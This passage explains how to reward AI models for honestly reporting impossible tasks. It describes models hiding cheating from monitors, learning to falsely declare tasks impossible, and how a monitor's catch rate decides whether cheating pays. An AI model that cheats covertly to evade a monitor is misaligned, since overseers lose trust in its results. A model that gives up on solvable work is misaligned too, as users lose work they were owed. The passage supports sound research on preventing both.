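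Rewarding correct reports that a task can't be done should help. In a mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), when cheating that a monitor detected earned no reward, concealed cheating spread on impossible tasks. When the designers also rewarded correct reports, concealed cheating still spread at first, but reporting gradually replaced it because reporting earned more reward.

The size of that reward matters, because a model could also learn to give up too easily. Suppose a share $u$ of the tasks is impossible, the model can't tell which, and it solves a share $s$ of the others. If a solution earns 1 and correctly reporting that a task is impossible earns $r$, then trying every task earns $(1-u)s$ on average and always reporting earns $ur$. With 20 percent impossible tasks, a 30 percent success rate on the others and $r = 0.5$, trying earns 0.24 and reporting earns 0.10, so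 the model should learn to keep trying. If half the tasks are impossible instead, trying earns 0.15 and reporting earns 0.25, so the model should learn to report every task as impossible.

The reward for an honest report must also exceed the average reward for cheating. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1 and a detected one earns nothing. If a monitor catches four in five cheats, cheating earns 0.2 on average, so a reward of 0.5 for an honest report is enough on tasks the model recognizes as impossible. If the monitor catches only two in five, cheating earns 0.6, more than the honest report. The trainer also has to know which tasks are impossible, perhaps by planting some, because rewarding every report would encourage the model to give up on tasks it could have solved.

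Experiments on how rewards can teach a model to bluff are recent and small. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to check a reward for this problem before training, and a schedule of rewards that avoids it. Its experiments used small models on an artificial task, a programming task and grade-school mathematics, so we don't yet know whether the method works for larger models or open-ended questions.
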